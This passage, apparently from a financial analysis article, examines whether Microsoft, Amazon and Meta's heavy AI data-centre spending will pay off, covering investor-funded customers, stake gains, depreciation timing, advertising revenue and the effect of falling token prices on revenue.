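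Most of the money must come from the developers' own customers and from other investors. Payments funded by customers can continue as long as the products sell, but those funded by investors stop if the investors lose confidence. The companies don't publish enough to show how much investors fund. If OpenAI failed while computing was scarce, Microsoft could rent OpenAI's capacity to someone else. That would be much harder if OpenAI failed because demand for AI had fallen.

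These stakes also distort profits. Microsoft's net income rose 32% in the latest quarter, but only 18% excluding gains and losses on OpenAI, according to 杨's *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (2026). Amazon's net income fell 2.4%, mainly because the year-earlier figure included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Operating income excludes such gains, so it is a better guide to whether the spending is paying off. Amazon's operating income rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion.

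### The companies' case

Jassy says that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which would be more than two million a year. Customers take the capacity almost as fast as Amazon can add it, and Jassy told investors in October that they "are gobbling it up," as D'Innocenzio reports. He expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to pass $1 trillion of annual revenue within five to ten years. Reaching $1 trillion would take annual growth of about 40% over five years or 18% over ten.

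Full data centres are good evidence that the companies haven't built too much so far. They are weaker evidence that this will still be true in 2030, because some of the largest customers are AI developers that depend on raising money to pay for their purchases.

The three companies' cloud businesses are also becoming more profitable. Their operating margins averaged 37.2% in the first quarter of 2026, up one percentage point from the previous quarter, according to Robeco. AWS earned $17.8 billion on $46.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter, a margin of about 39%, up from 35% a year earlier.

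But margins look best while depreciation is still catching up. Companies don't start depreciating a building or server until it is ready for use, and Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter alone was $75.9 billion. If Amazon spent at that rate for a year and used the five-year assumptions above, its depreciation would rise by about $10 billion a quarter. AWS revenue growth of 40% would bring in an extra $18 billion a quarter, enough to cover the depreciation with $8 billion left for electricity, staff and profit. Growth of 20% would bring in only $9 billion, and the margin would fall. (Some of the spending is for warehouses, and charges on older servers will end, so the true increase would be somewhat smaller.)

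Some of the benefit of AI spending is not recorded as AI revenue. Meta uses AI to choose which posts and ads people see, and its third-quarter revenue grew by 26%, or about $13 billion. If AI caused half of that growth, which is only an assumption, it added about $27 billion a year in revenue. Each year of capital spending at Meta's planned level, about $140 billion, adds about $19 billion to annual depreciation. The added revenue would cover that, but Meta would need another gain of the same size every year it kept spending at this level. So far its operating income has fallen, partly because of legal settlements.

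Other advertising businesses are growing more slowly. Amazon's advertising revenue rose 11% to $19.64 billion, according to Xinhua, and Microsoft's search and advertising revenue rose 12%, excluding what it pays other companies for traffic, according to 杨. Advertising alone could not fill Bain's gap. Meta's total revenue and Amazon's advertising revenue come to about $340 billion a year, so doubling both would cover only 8% of $4.2 trillion.

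### Whether cheaper AI brings in more or less money

AI is getting cheaper to run, which could raise or lower total revenue. If a provider halves its price and customers use three times as much, revenue rises by 50%. If they use only one and a half times as much, revenue falls by a quarter.

In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that running a very large language model will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. If prices fall as far as costs, customers must use at least ten times as much AI in 2030 as in 2025 for revenue to stay the same, which requires usage to grow by about 58% a year.

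Recent growth has been much faster. Amazon's Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, while spending by Fortune 500 customers rose nearly sevenfold. If other customers' spending grew at a similar rate, revenue per token fell by about 60%. But better models caused much of this growth, so it doesn't show that customers would respond as strongly to lower prices alone.

Revenue also depends on how companies charge. When a customer pays a fixed monthly fee per employee, heavier use raises the provider's costs but not its revenue. Microsoft is moving some Copilot customers to billing by use, which lets its revenue grow with the amount of work the AI does.

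Even if total revenue rises, falling prices hurt the owners of older equipment. Suppose a rack earns $2 million in its first year and produces the same number of tokens every year. If token prices fall steadily by a total of 90% over five years, the rack earns about $4.9 million in its first five years instead of $10 million, and 41% of that comes in the first year. If a company spread the rack's cost evenly over those years, it would overstate its early profits and understate its later ones.

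Gartner's forecast overstates this effect, because part of the saving comes from better model design and keeping chips busier, which would help old racks produce more tokens too. Long fixed-price contracts also protect the owners as long as their customers can pay.
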